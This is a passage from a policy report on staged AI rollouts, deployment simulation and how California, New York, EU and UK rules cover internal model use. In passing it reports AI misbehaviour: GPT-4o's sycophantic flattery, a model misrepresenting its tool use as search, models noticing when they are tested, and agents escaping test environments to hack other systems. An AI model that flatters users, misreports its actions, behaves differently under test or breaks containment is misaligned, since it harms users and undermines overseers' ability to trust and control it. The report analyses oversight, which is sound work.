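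Partners and the developer must report incidents to each other. Partners should tell the developer about misuse, unauthorised accounts and unwanted actions by the model, within a fixed time. The developer should warn partners about faults that its own staff find. Anthropic's staff found faults in Mythos Preview while partners were probably already using it.

Developers that keep records of use can learn of some incidents without help from partners. Since June, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention of all traffic on models of this class, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. But some security customers that already had a zero data retention agreement can now keep it for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic finishes a system that monitors records stored on the customer's own infrastructure. Anthropic has fewer records from these customers to examine after an incident, so it depends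 more on them to report one.

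## Review during a gradual rollout

In a gradual rollout, a developer gives a new model to a small share of users, watches what happens and then decides whether to give it to more. The developer can't check the background and security of everyone who uses a public chatbot, as it can for 200 partner organisations, but it can control how many people get the model at once. Each expansion is a separate safety decision, based on evidence gathered since launch.

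### How a staged release works

Software companies have long released updates in stages. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the small first release a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas.

The developer first chooses what share of users gets the new version. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives, so sending it only 5% of traffic keeps the overall failure rate to 1%. A smaller share does less damage but takes longer to produce evidence.

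The other users stay on the old version and serve as a comparison group. In Google's example, the fault was barely visible in the service's overall error rate and became obvious only when engineers looked at each version separately. Google also warns against switching everyone and comparing results before and after, because something else may have changed in the meantime. That warning applies to chatbots too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026) found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this variation.

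The observation period that follows has to be long enough to include the kinds of use that matter. A stage that lasts only a weekend, for example, would miss most office work.

Before the first user gets the model, the developer should write down its criteria for expanding the rollout. For a frontier model, these might be no confirmed severe failures, no rise in deception compared with the old model, and no serious alerts left uninvestigated. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes stricter rules for riskier changes, covering how many users are included, how long the stage lasts, who approves the change and who can reverse it.

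If the model fails a criterion, the developer pauses the expansion or rolls back, returning users to the old version. Software can trigger either step automatically. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI agents, suggests triggers such as data leaks or an abnormal pattern of tool use.

These methods come from ordinary software, where a computer can count the errors that failed requests produce. Harmful advice produces no error message, so someone has to recognise it as harmful. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that research on canary releases concerns software judged on engagement or system performance, and that few researchers have formally studied how well it applies to models whose inputs keep changing.

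### What a single launch date hides

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but different groups got it at different times.

| When | Who had access |
|---|---|
| Weeks before launch | OpenAI staff, after a first period of restricted use |
| 3 September | A limited set of organisations |
| "In the coming days" | Paying ChatGPT users and software developers |
| Advanced hacking work, from launch | A small group of testers, then more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue |

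Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) gives the dates for organisations and paying users. A launch-based record would show one launch and, if staff had finished the required reviews, a completion rate of 100%. It would show the same if OpenAI had opened the model to everyone that morning. It would omit the decision to extend access from organisations to subscribers, and the evidence for that decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the order of access for hacking work but gives no minimum time or criteria for widening access.

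Stages can also serve purposes other than testing. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI limited the first stage to businesses to give those businesses time to fix vulnerabilities, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview.

A developer can change a model's safeguards during a rollout without changing the number of users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first and planned to adjust them after launch. Loosening a filter needs a dated decision, as adding users does.

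A document's publication date can be misleading for the same reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, the launch date, but OpenAI added two more models to it on 22 September and a set of always-on agents, called dots, on 29 September. Someone who recorded only that launch date could wrongly assume that the original card covered the agents.

### How many sessions it takes to see a failure

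If a new model does something seriously harmful in one of every 100,000 sessions, and the public product has ten million sessions a day, the model would cause about 100 such failures a day after full release. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate per session. This is the formula used earlier to show how little a 24-hour staff review could detect.

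| Sessions | How a rollout could reach that number | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.2% of traffic for one day | 18% | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 1% of traffic for one day | 63% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 1% of traffic for three days | 95% | 3 |
| 10 million | All traffic for one day | Almost 100% | 100 |

A developer that expands the rollout after 20,000 sessions will miss this failure about four times out of five. If those sessions contain no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 6,700. A rate just under that limit would still mean almost 1,500 failures a day at full release.

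As the last column shows, a developer relying on users to reveal a failure must expect it to happen three times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. That might be acceptable if the failure is a ruined spreadsheet, but not if the model helps someone build a weapon. Evidence about the most severe harms therefore has to come from tests done before anyone outside the developer gets the model.

Many failures also occur with the old model, so the developer needs to detect an increase. Suppose the old model deceives users in 10 of every 100,000 sessions and the new one in 20. In 20,000 sessions with each model, the developer would expect about two cases from the old model and four from the new one, a difference that chance could easily explain. With 300,000 sessions each, the expected counts would be about 30 and 60, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

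Staff will want to check the results every day, but repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If they test each day's data separately for two weeks, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, they have a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. Staff who expand the rollout on the first day that the numbers look good can also miss a real problem. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* therefore calls for either statistical methods designed for repeated checks or fixed limits, such as stopping after the first confirmed severe failure. Tracking several measures at once makes the statistics harder. *SQR* (2018), which describes LinkedIn's system for deciding when to widen an experiment, offers a statistical guarantee for one measure but not for several.

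Even with the right statistics, a short rollout stage with few users will probably miss very rare harms. If a failure happens once in ten million sessions, three days at 1% of traffic give only a 3% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance would take 30 million sessions, or three full days with every user on the new model, which means the rollout would already be complete.

Other harms take longer to appear. A user may slowly become dependent on a chatbot, or a company may release software containing a security flaw that the model introduced weeks earlier. A three-day stage would show neither, however many people took part. The developer could keep some users on the old model for months as a comparison, but *SQR* left open how to decide when this is worthwhile.

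The formula also assumes that someone notices every failure. If monitoring catches only one in ten, the chance of finding the failure in 300,000 sessions drops from 95% to 26%, and the developer would need three million sessions to get back to 95%. If monitoring cannot detect the failure at all, more sessions won't help.

Finally, later users may behave differently from early ones. If someone published a way around the safeguards a week after general release, the failure rate could jump overnight, and reviewers could not have predicted this from the first week's sessions, however many were harmless.

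### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually candid account of OpenAI's decision to roll out an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which was already in wide use. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update had looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and tracking their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new version, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No evaluation in the deployment process specifically measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh good evaluation and A/B test results against a few testers' unease, and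 it launched the update based on the results.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched the results over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users around this time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

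A bigger A/B test would probably not have changed OpenAI's decision. The test measured whether people liked the model's answers, and people often like flattery, so adding more users might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

A slower rollout might have helped more. OpenAI monitored the update closely for two days, but only after all users had it. If it had paused at 5% of users for the weekend, staff might have found the problem before the other 95% received the update, although with fewer complaints they might also have taken longer to notice.

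OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch. Using volunteers is fairer than choosing people at random because they have agreed to use something unfinished, but they are unlikely to be typical users.

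The promise about blocking launches matters most for measurement. In April, a count of rollout expansions that went ahead despite unmet criteria would have been zero, because none of OpenAI's criteria covered the testers' unease. Under the new rule, launching despite a serious objection from testers could count as a breach.

### Simulating a release before anyone is exposed

A developer can get some of the evidence a rollout would provide before giving anyone the model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) described a method called Deployment Simulation. Researchers take recent conversations with an older model, remove the older model's last answer and have the new model write a replacement. An AI grader checks the replacements for misbehaviour, and the share that contain it is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after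 release. Researchers can later test the forecast by grading the new model's real conversations in the same way.

OpenAI tried this on 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools, across several GPT-5 models. It used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

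One advantage of simulated conversations is that they look real to the model, which makes it less likely to behave better than usual. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all traditional evaluations.

The full paper by Williams and colleagues reports more mixed results for the forecasts. For prohibited content whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed a lot, but nobody knows before a release which behaviours those will be.

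The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The previous model did this in 11 of every 100,000 answers. The simulation-based forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7, but the actual rate was 35.2. The paper attributes most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, so better engineering may reduce it.

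OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered because researchers recorded them before seeing the results. However, the team improved its method and revised the forecasts after the model's release, though still before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts are therefore a fair test of the method's accuracy, but weaker evidence that OpenAI could have had them in time for the launch decision.

The study also shows that a search for new problems can miss rare ones. The team looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 samples from GPT-5.4's real use, and assumed it would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, the team could rule out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. The imaginary failure at 1 in 100,000 would have appeared about seven times and could have gone unnoticed, even though it would happen 100 times a day at full release.

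Simulating agents is harder because their actions change files and other systems. OpenAI has another AI model make up plausible responses from those systems, so the new model can't damage anything real. For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks. The monitor found 34 actions by Astra that were serious or worse, compared with 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra's advantage was slightly larger when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed these signs. This is reassuring, though a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

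*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes shadow deployment, in which the new model answers live requests but users see only the old model's answers. This gives reviewers current data instead of old conversations, but it can't show how people would react to the new answers, and sycophancy causes harm through those reactions.

Forecasts are probably most useful for setting the criteria of the first stage. If the simulation predicts 10 cases per 100,000 answers and the rate among the first 1% of users is 30, the developer should pause and find out why, even if it would otherwise have accepted that rate.

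### Indicators for each stage

A board can follow a rollout with four indicators. The table applies them to an imaginary developer with ten million sessions a day. The developer planned to keep the model at 1% of traffic for at least three days and at 10% for at least four, with a signed review before each expansion.

The product team moved to 10% at the start of day 4, but the reviewer did not approve this until the end of day 5. The reviewer then approved full release at the end of day 6, a day early. A serious failure began at the start of day 7. Staff confirmed it two days later, and the last user was back on the old model a day after that.

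| Indicator | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure before review | Sessions beyond the level that reviewers had approved | 1.8 million |
| Time at each stage | Days with an unchanged configuration, compared with the minimum | 3 of 3 days at 1%; 3 of 4 days at 10% |
| Expansions with criteria unmet | Expansions that broke any criterion set beforehand, out of all expansions | 2 of 2 |
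| Time to roll back | From the first harmful event until the last user leaves the new version | 3 days |

The team had approval for 1% of traffic but used 10% for two days. The extra 9% came to 900,000 sessions a day, so exposure before review was 1.8 million sessions. The natural limit for this measure is zero. The same figures can later be used to calculate review coverage weighted by exposure.

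The count of days at each stage should restart when engineers change the model or its safeguards. Each stage also needs a minimum number of sessions, because three days with a few hundred users would meet a time requirement but provide almost no evidence about rare failures.

When staff count expansions that went ahead with unmet criteria, they should treat any criterion that nobody measured as unmet. They should use the criteria as they stood when the stage began, because a team could otherwise pass by rewriting them. If a manager waives a criterion, even for a good reason, staff should still count the expansion and record the manager's name and reason beside it.

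The measured time to roll back an update depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update took about a day from the decision to reverse it, but about five days from when the first users received it. Most of the delay came from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. The developer should separately record how long it takes to notice the problem, decide what to do and restore the old model. It should also rehearse the restoration before the first stage to check that the old model still works at full scale.

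The acceptable rollback time depends on how many people have the model. If a model causes 100 failures a day at full release, a rollback that takes three days allows 300 failures, compared with three if the model receives only 1% of traffic. Even after a rollback, an attacker keeps any working exploit the model has written, and a file that an agent deleted may be permanently lost.

Slow rollouts also have a downside. If Astra really does misbehave about half as often as Sol, every extra week at a small share of traffic leaves most users with the worse-behaved model. But Astra is much better at hacking, so its rarer failures could do more harm. A developer should be able to expand early for safety reasons, provided that someone signs the decision and the board sees it as an exception.

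## What laws require developers to report about internal use

Laws in California, New York and the European Union (EU) let developers choose the stages of a rollout. These laws also cover some uses of a model before any customer has it, and the two states require regular reports on the risks of internal use.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, but the state has since amended it, so older summaries may be out of date. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and treats internal use almost exactly as California's law does. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out how its signatories will meet those duties.

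RAISE applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its duties on internal use fall only on "large developers", which had revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A company that used its models only internally might never earn that much, and then it would not have to report internal use to the state, however capable its models were. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to release nothing before it has built a superintelligence, could be in that position.

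| Kind of use | SB 53 and RAISE | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use | Review of risk assessments before "extensive" internal use; quarterly summary of internal-use risk | Probably covered once staff in the EU use the model in a working system; disputed |
| Automated research | No separate trigger; same rules as for staff use | Probably covered if the research serves a product; exempt if its sole purpose is scientific |
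| Partner access | Public transparency report before access, unless the partner is mainly testing | Model report when the developer places the model on the market |
| Gradual rollout | Transparency report before the first outside user; no new duty at each stage | Model report at the start; update if the safety justification no longer holds |

The state laws work mainly through a framework that each large developer writes and publishes, so the developer itself decides much of what it must do before staff use a model.

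### Access by a third party

Both state laws define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, as Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. A developer must publish a transparency report about a new frontier model before deploying it. Employees are not third parties, so a company can give a model to its whole workforce without deploying it in this sense.

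Partners are third parties, so giving them early access can start the duty to publish weeks before a general launch. California's definition excludes access that is primarily for developing or evaluating the model, so a developer could delay its report by loosely describing its partners as testers.

This may matter for Claude Mythos Preview, which many partners received weeks before Anthropic published the model's system card on 7 April 2026. California's duty had arguably begun if those partners were already using the model to secure their own software, but not if they were mainly evaluating it. Anthropic has not described the early access in enough detail to tell.

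Once a model has its first outside user, the state laws require little further reporting during a gradual rollout. A developer that expands access from 1% of users to everyone in a day must make the same report as one that takes a month. A developer may have to report again if it substantially modifies the model, but it describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

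### When internal use becomes "extensive"

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how these laws treat internal use: the laws' scope is unclear, they rely on fixed assessments of systems that keep changing, and regulators know much less than the companies they oversee.

Both state laws require a large developer's framework to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so it is unclear which internal use the requirement covers. The word could refer to the number of users, the length of use, the computing power involved or how far the company relies on the results.

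Internal use can be extensive by one of these measures and not by another. Suppose 5,000 employees each ask a new model a few questions a day, 50 researchers run agents on it for 10,000 hours a week, and another agent can change the company's security settings. The first use is extensive by headcount and the second by computing power. The third may be the most dangerous, but it is hardly extensive in any ordinary sense.

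Kwon and Casper describe two ways to decide which internal uses the rules should cover. A functional test would depend on whether the company relies on the system for consequential work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. That test would cover the agent with access to security settings, but regulators would have to trust the company's account of its own use. A mechanical test, such as a limit on the total computing power a model uses before review, is easier to check and harder to game, but it would miss a dangerous use that takes little computing power. Regulators could combine the two, so that the mechanical limit still applies when a company describes its use too favorably.

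Until a state defines the term, companies will define it themselves, and at least one large developer interprets its duty narrowly. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internally deployed models "in some cases", and only for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. SB 53 gives those risks as just one example, requiring developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". An employee who used an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack would also create a risk from internal use, even if the model had not circumvented oversight.

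OpenAI addresses some of that risk elsewhere in the same document, through staff screening, limits on access to unreleased models and monitoring for unusual activity. It also has a separate Preparedness Framework, which it says can go beyond the law. Its employees may be well protected in practice, but its legal framework, as written, looks narrower in scope than the statute.

New York's law is also limited to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. This hardly matters for a public model, which will have users in New York. But a company that trains and uses an internal model entirely in California may have no duties under the law for that model.

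### The quarterly summaries

Every quarter, large developers must send each state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. California also lets a developer set another reasonable schedule if it tells the state. These two laws require the most frequent reports of those Kwon and Casper compare, and the summaries are due whether or not the company launches anything.

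Quarterly summaries can still arrive too late to tell a state about an internal model while staff are using it. If a company gives staff a model on 2 January, discovers serious problems in February and withdraws it on 20 March, the state will first read about the model in the summary at the end of March. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for only six weeks before the company announced it, so the whole period could have fallen between two summaries.

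The summaries are also hard to check because neither law requires developers to include the test results, methods or incident logs behind them. A developer could write "we assessed the risk from internal use and found it low" after a month of testing or after a single meeting. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has written a guide to what a fuller report could contain, but the laws do not require that level of detail.

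The public sees none of this reporting. Developers must publish transparency reports only when a third party gets access to the model, and the quarterly summaries are confidential. METR argued in 2025 that people have a right to know what risks a model poses to them before its launch, but the state laws give that information to officials at most.

### Whether EU law covers staff use

SB 53 and RAISE explicitly mention internal use, but the EU's AI Act does not, so lawyers have to work out from its general terms whether it covers a model that only employees use. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) gives the fullest argument that it does, but acknowledges that the question remains open.

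The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use". A developer that gives its Dublin staff a coding agent built on an unreleased model seems to be putting a system into service.

The Act treats an AI system and the general-purpose model inside it separately. For general-purpose models, the clause on scope mentions only "placing on the market", so a developer could argue that the Act's rules for these models do not apply to one that has never left the company.

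Apollo responds by citing Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which says that a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Developers usually connect the models their staff use to tools, files and company systems, so most internal use would qualify.

This reading is plausible, but a recital helps courts interpret a law and does not create duties by itself. A court could give "placing on the market" its ordinary meaning. Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion as Apollo, but they cite Apollo's memorandum for it, so their agreement adds little independent support.

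Kwon and Casper write that EU regulators mainly receive a company's high-level safety framework for internal-only systems, because the detailed Model Reports are due only when a company places a model on the market. But if Recital 97 means that an internal model counts as placed on the market, a Model Report should be due for it too, which Kwon and Casper do not mention. Either the Act covers less internal use than they suggest, or developers owe regulators more documents than they describe.

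Apollo argues that the Act could apply when staff in the EU use an internal system, or when they only receive output from a system running abroad. In the second case, the Act could cover a developer that runs an agent in California and sends the code it writes to engineers in Dublin.

### The research exemptions

Two exemptions could remove some internal use from the Act, and they cover different things.

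Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Apollo reads "put into service" as including internal service, so the exemption would end when staff begin real work with the model. A developer that takes the phrase to mean only service to outside customers could claim the exemption for months of staff use.

Article 2(6) exempts systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. The Act does not define scientific research but contrasts it with research aimed at products. Apollo looks to the EU's chemicals law, under which scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and on a laboratory scale. Apollo's examples include an AI model built to simulate how a fruit fly moves, and "model organisms", which are AI models that researchers give a particular flaw to study it.

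An agent that helps to train a company's next commercial model would not meet this test, because its research serves a product. If the Commission accepts Apollo's reading, this would be true even when the developer sincerely calls the agent a research tool. Apollo notes that the Commission could instead choose a broader definition that includes some very large research projects.

It is harder to tell whether the Act covers safety evaluations. A hacking test on an unreleased model looks like the testing that Article 2(8) exempts, but staff elsewhere in the company may already be using the same model for their work. If the exemption applies to each session separately, most of the company's riskiest tests could fall outside the Act. If it ends for the whole model once staff start using it, later tests would be covered.

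### The EU inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission may soon have to take a position on this because of the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's disclosure that its agents also left a test environment and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) said that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

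Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. This argument is stronger for the test itself than for the break-in that followed, because Hugging Face was not part of any test environment and was broken into regardless of what OpenAI called the exercise. But the Act's duties apply to models and systems, so the Commission would still have to show that the Act covered the model at the time.

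OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission's AI Office, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes. Under the Code of Practice, signatories report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. But OpenAI also told the public about the incident, so its report to the AI Office does not prove that it was required to report. An investigation could settle what a company must report even when it would prefer not to.

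The Commission has had powers to pursue such cases since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. New York's maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, a first fine in New York would be at most about 0.2% of that revenue.

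### Small changes that never trigger a review

The second gap Kwon and Casper describe concerns models that change after an assessment. They imagine a company that assesses an internal system in January. Throughout February, staff fine-tune it daily, connect it to more tools and change how teams work with it. By March the system may be able to do much more than it could in January. But if each change is too small to matter under the company's own criteria, no duty to disclose ever arises.

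Suppose a company must report any change that raises a model's score on a hacking test by five points or more. Twenty changes of two points each would raise the score by 40 points without triggering a report. If the company instead compared each version with the last one it had assessed, the third change would trigger a report.

Both state laws require a company's framework to describe the criteria it uses to decide when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures, but they let the company choose both the criteria and the version to compare against. The quarterly summary would arrive in April, and the company could describe the system in general terms without mentioning how much it had changed since January.

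The EU's Code does better on this point. Signatories must reassess a model when they cross certain thresholds, including increases in computing power and access to new tools. They must also update a Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined their earlier case for the model's safety. In the January example, the new tools alone might be enough. But the company still judges what is material, and outsiders can't easily see which changes it decided to ignore.

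OpenAI says that, under the Code, it updates a model's report after a serious incident, if further training materially changes the model's capabilities, or if new uses or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase the risk. For its most capable models, it also decides at least every six months whether an update is due. It will not consider one necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

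The last exception makes more sense for a public model that is about to be replaced than for an internal one, because staff may keep using the old internal model after the new one comes out. A company that releases models every few weeks could also use this exception repeatedly.

### What regulators can find out

Regulators hear about a public model from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, even if its developer tells them nothing, but they have few such sources for an internal model. This is Kwon and Casper's third gap, and the laws only partly close it.

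New York's registration rule does the most to help a regulator identify which developers to watch. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must register by 1 January 2027 and renew every two years, and that on 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law. The register lists companies but not their internal models, and California has no register.

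The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, far more than any state can obtain under SB 53 or RAISE. The lack of a register would be a serious problem, because officials would first have to know which developer to ask. The bill also defines deployment as access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules would not apply to a model used only internally.

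Developers must report certain failures to regulators after they happen, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers must state in the report whether the incident involved internal use. But the definition of a reportable incident is fairly strict. Under New York's RAISE Act, loss of control of a model and theft of its weights both count if they result in death or bodily injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, with no reported injuries, would have to meet another part of the definition.

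Employees may know about problems that never become incidents. SB 53 requires large developers to give certain staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on what the company has done. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This may not include an ordinary engineer who notices a coding agent hiding its actions. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in RAISE.

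None of this lets a state check whether a quarterly summary is accurate. Six companies have voluntarily promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. A proposed successor to New York's law would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The proposal would also give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop their models, which could include training and automated research.

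### The UK committee's report

The UK has no law on frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release, but developers cooperate voluntarily and the institute is not a regulator. After the Hugging Face incident, Chi Onwurah, who chairs a parliamentary committee on science, wrote to the government to ask what companies had to report about such events and whether those rules were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

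*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. One is insufficient controls on training, containment and internal deployment before release. Others include the lack of compulsory incident reporting, a legal right to examine models and a power to stop their deployment.

It is sensible to treat internal deployment as a separate gap, because a country could require developers to submit safety evidence before every release and still have no authority over how they use a model internally in the months before. The other gaps also matter for internal use, since a rule on it would be hard to enforce without the right to examine models and the power to stop their use.

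The government has not yet proposed such a rule. In evidence to MPs on 30 November, transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Prime Minister set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He wants developers to report incidents rapidly and suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies. They could then see how staff use AI as it happens, which a quarterly summary would not allow. However, the principles are meant to start an international discussion and do not specify which internal uses should need approval.

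### Amodei's proposed wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed regulating automated research by requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He would combine this rule with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

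The wait would fill a gap in existing laws, none of which has a separate trigger for automated research. It would also apply regardless of launch date. If the wait had started when Anthropic's staff received Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, the model could not have helped to build its successor until 25 April under the shorter limit, or 25 May under the longer one. Anthropic's staff found the most worrying incidents before 7 April, so the company would have known about them before the model began that work.

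But they found those incidents by using the model, often for coding. The wait would prevent much of the use that reveals problems if ordinary coding at an AI company counts as helping to build the next model, but if it doesn't count, a company could describe much of its research as ordinary coding. The law would also have to define "much stronger" and say whether the wait starts when training ends, when staff first use the model or when a review is complete. A wait that starts before the review could end before reviewers get access.

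Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The concern has some basis, because large developers could withstand a three-month wait more easily than small ones. But the proposal would delay only models much stronger than earlier ones, and Anthropic is among the few companies likely to build them.

### Objections about burden and confidentiality

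Kwon and Casper acknowledge that regulators could burden useful research if they treated every internal experiment as a deployment, since the same system can do useful work while helping researchers improve it. They argue that internal oversight need not add much burden, because developers already carry out safety measures for public models and could apply them to comparable internal ones.

That reply understates the burden if each configuration needs its own full review. A developer with four launches a year and 60 internal configurations would have to do 15 times as many reviews. The burden is more manageable if reviewers reuse results across configurations, as they can for partner releases. The states now ask for roughly four short summaries a year, which cost a company worth billions very little. The objection is stronger against future rules that would require underlying data for every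 change.

Confidentiality is a harder problem because an account of a company's internal models could reveal how it trains them, what they can do and where their safeguards are weak. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would value this information, and a government office that collected it from every developer would itself become an attractive target.

New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, which prevents competitors from requesting them but doesn't protect them from hackers. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could share confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Each state would then not need to build its own system, but a single breach could expose reports from several states.

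Regulators inspect some other industries more closely. US nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit detailed trial plans before they test a product on people. Kwon and Casper cite these examples as evidence that officials can check sensitive information without publishing it. The comparison is fair on secrecy, but nuclear and drug regulators have had decades to hire specialists, and a new state office may struggle to recruit people who can interpret a frontier model's test results.

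Companies sometimes argue for secrecy on safety grounds. When METR assessed how fast AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Byrne raised the redactions with the Prime Minister as a reason to doubt that developers would accept his principles. Anthropic's reason may be a good one for keeping the evidence from the public and competitors, but it is a much weaker reason for keeping it from a regulator that can store it securely. Neither state law currently requires a developer to give a regulator such evidence.

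## How to define and calculate review coverage

The state laws leave each developer to decide what counts as extensive internal use and how much a model must change before it needs another assessment. A board that wants to know its company's review coverage therefore has to define the measure itself. Review coverage is the share of deployments, or of their exposure (the amount of use they receive), that falls under a completed and still valid review.

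### The deployment register

The calculation starts with a deployment register, which lists every configuration in use and records who or what uses it and which review covers it. Large banks keep a similar list of the models they use, for example, to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. The current US rules are in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three banking agencies jointly issued on 17 April. It replaced a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, so comparisons between AI developers and banks that rely on the letter are out of date.

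According to the guidance, banks commonly keep information on all models "under development or in use". An AI developer could adopt that wording unchanged, because it applies whether or not a model has launched. The agencies also want banks to consider models together, since several may rely on the same data or assumptions. At an AI company, agents built on the same snapshot share its faults, so each agent's entry should name the snapshot.

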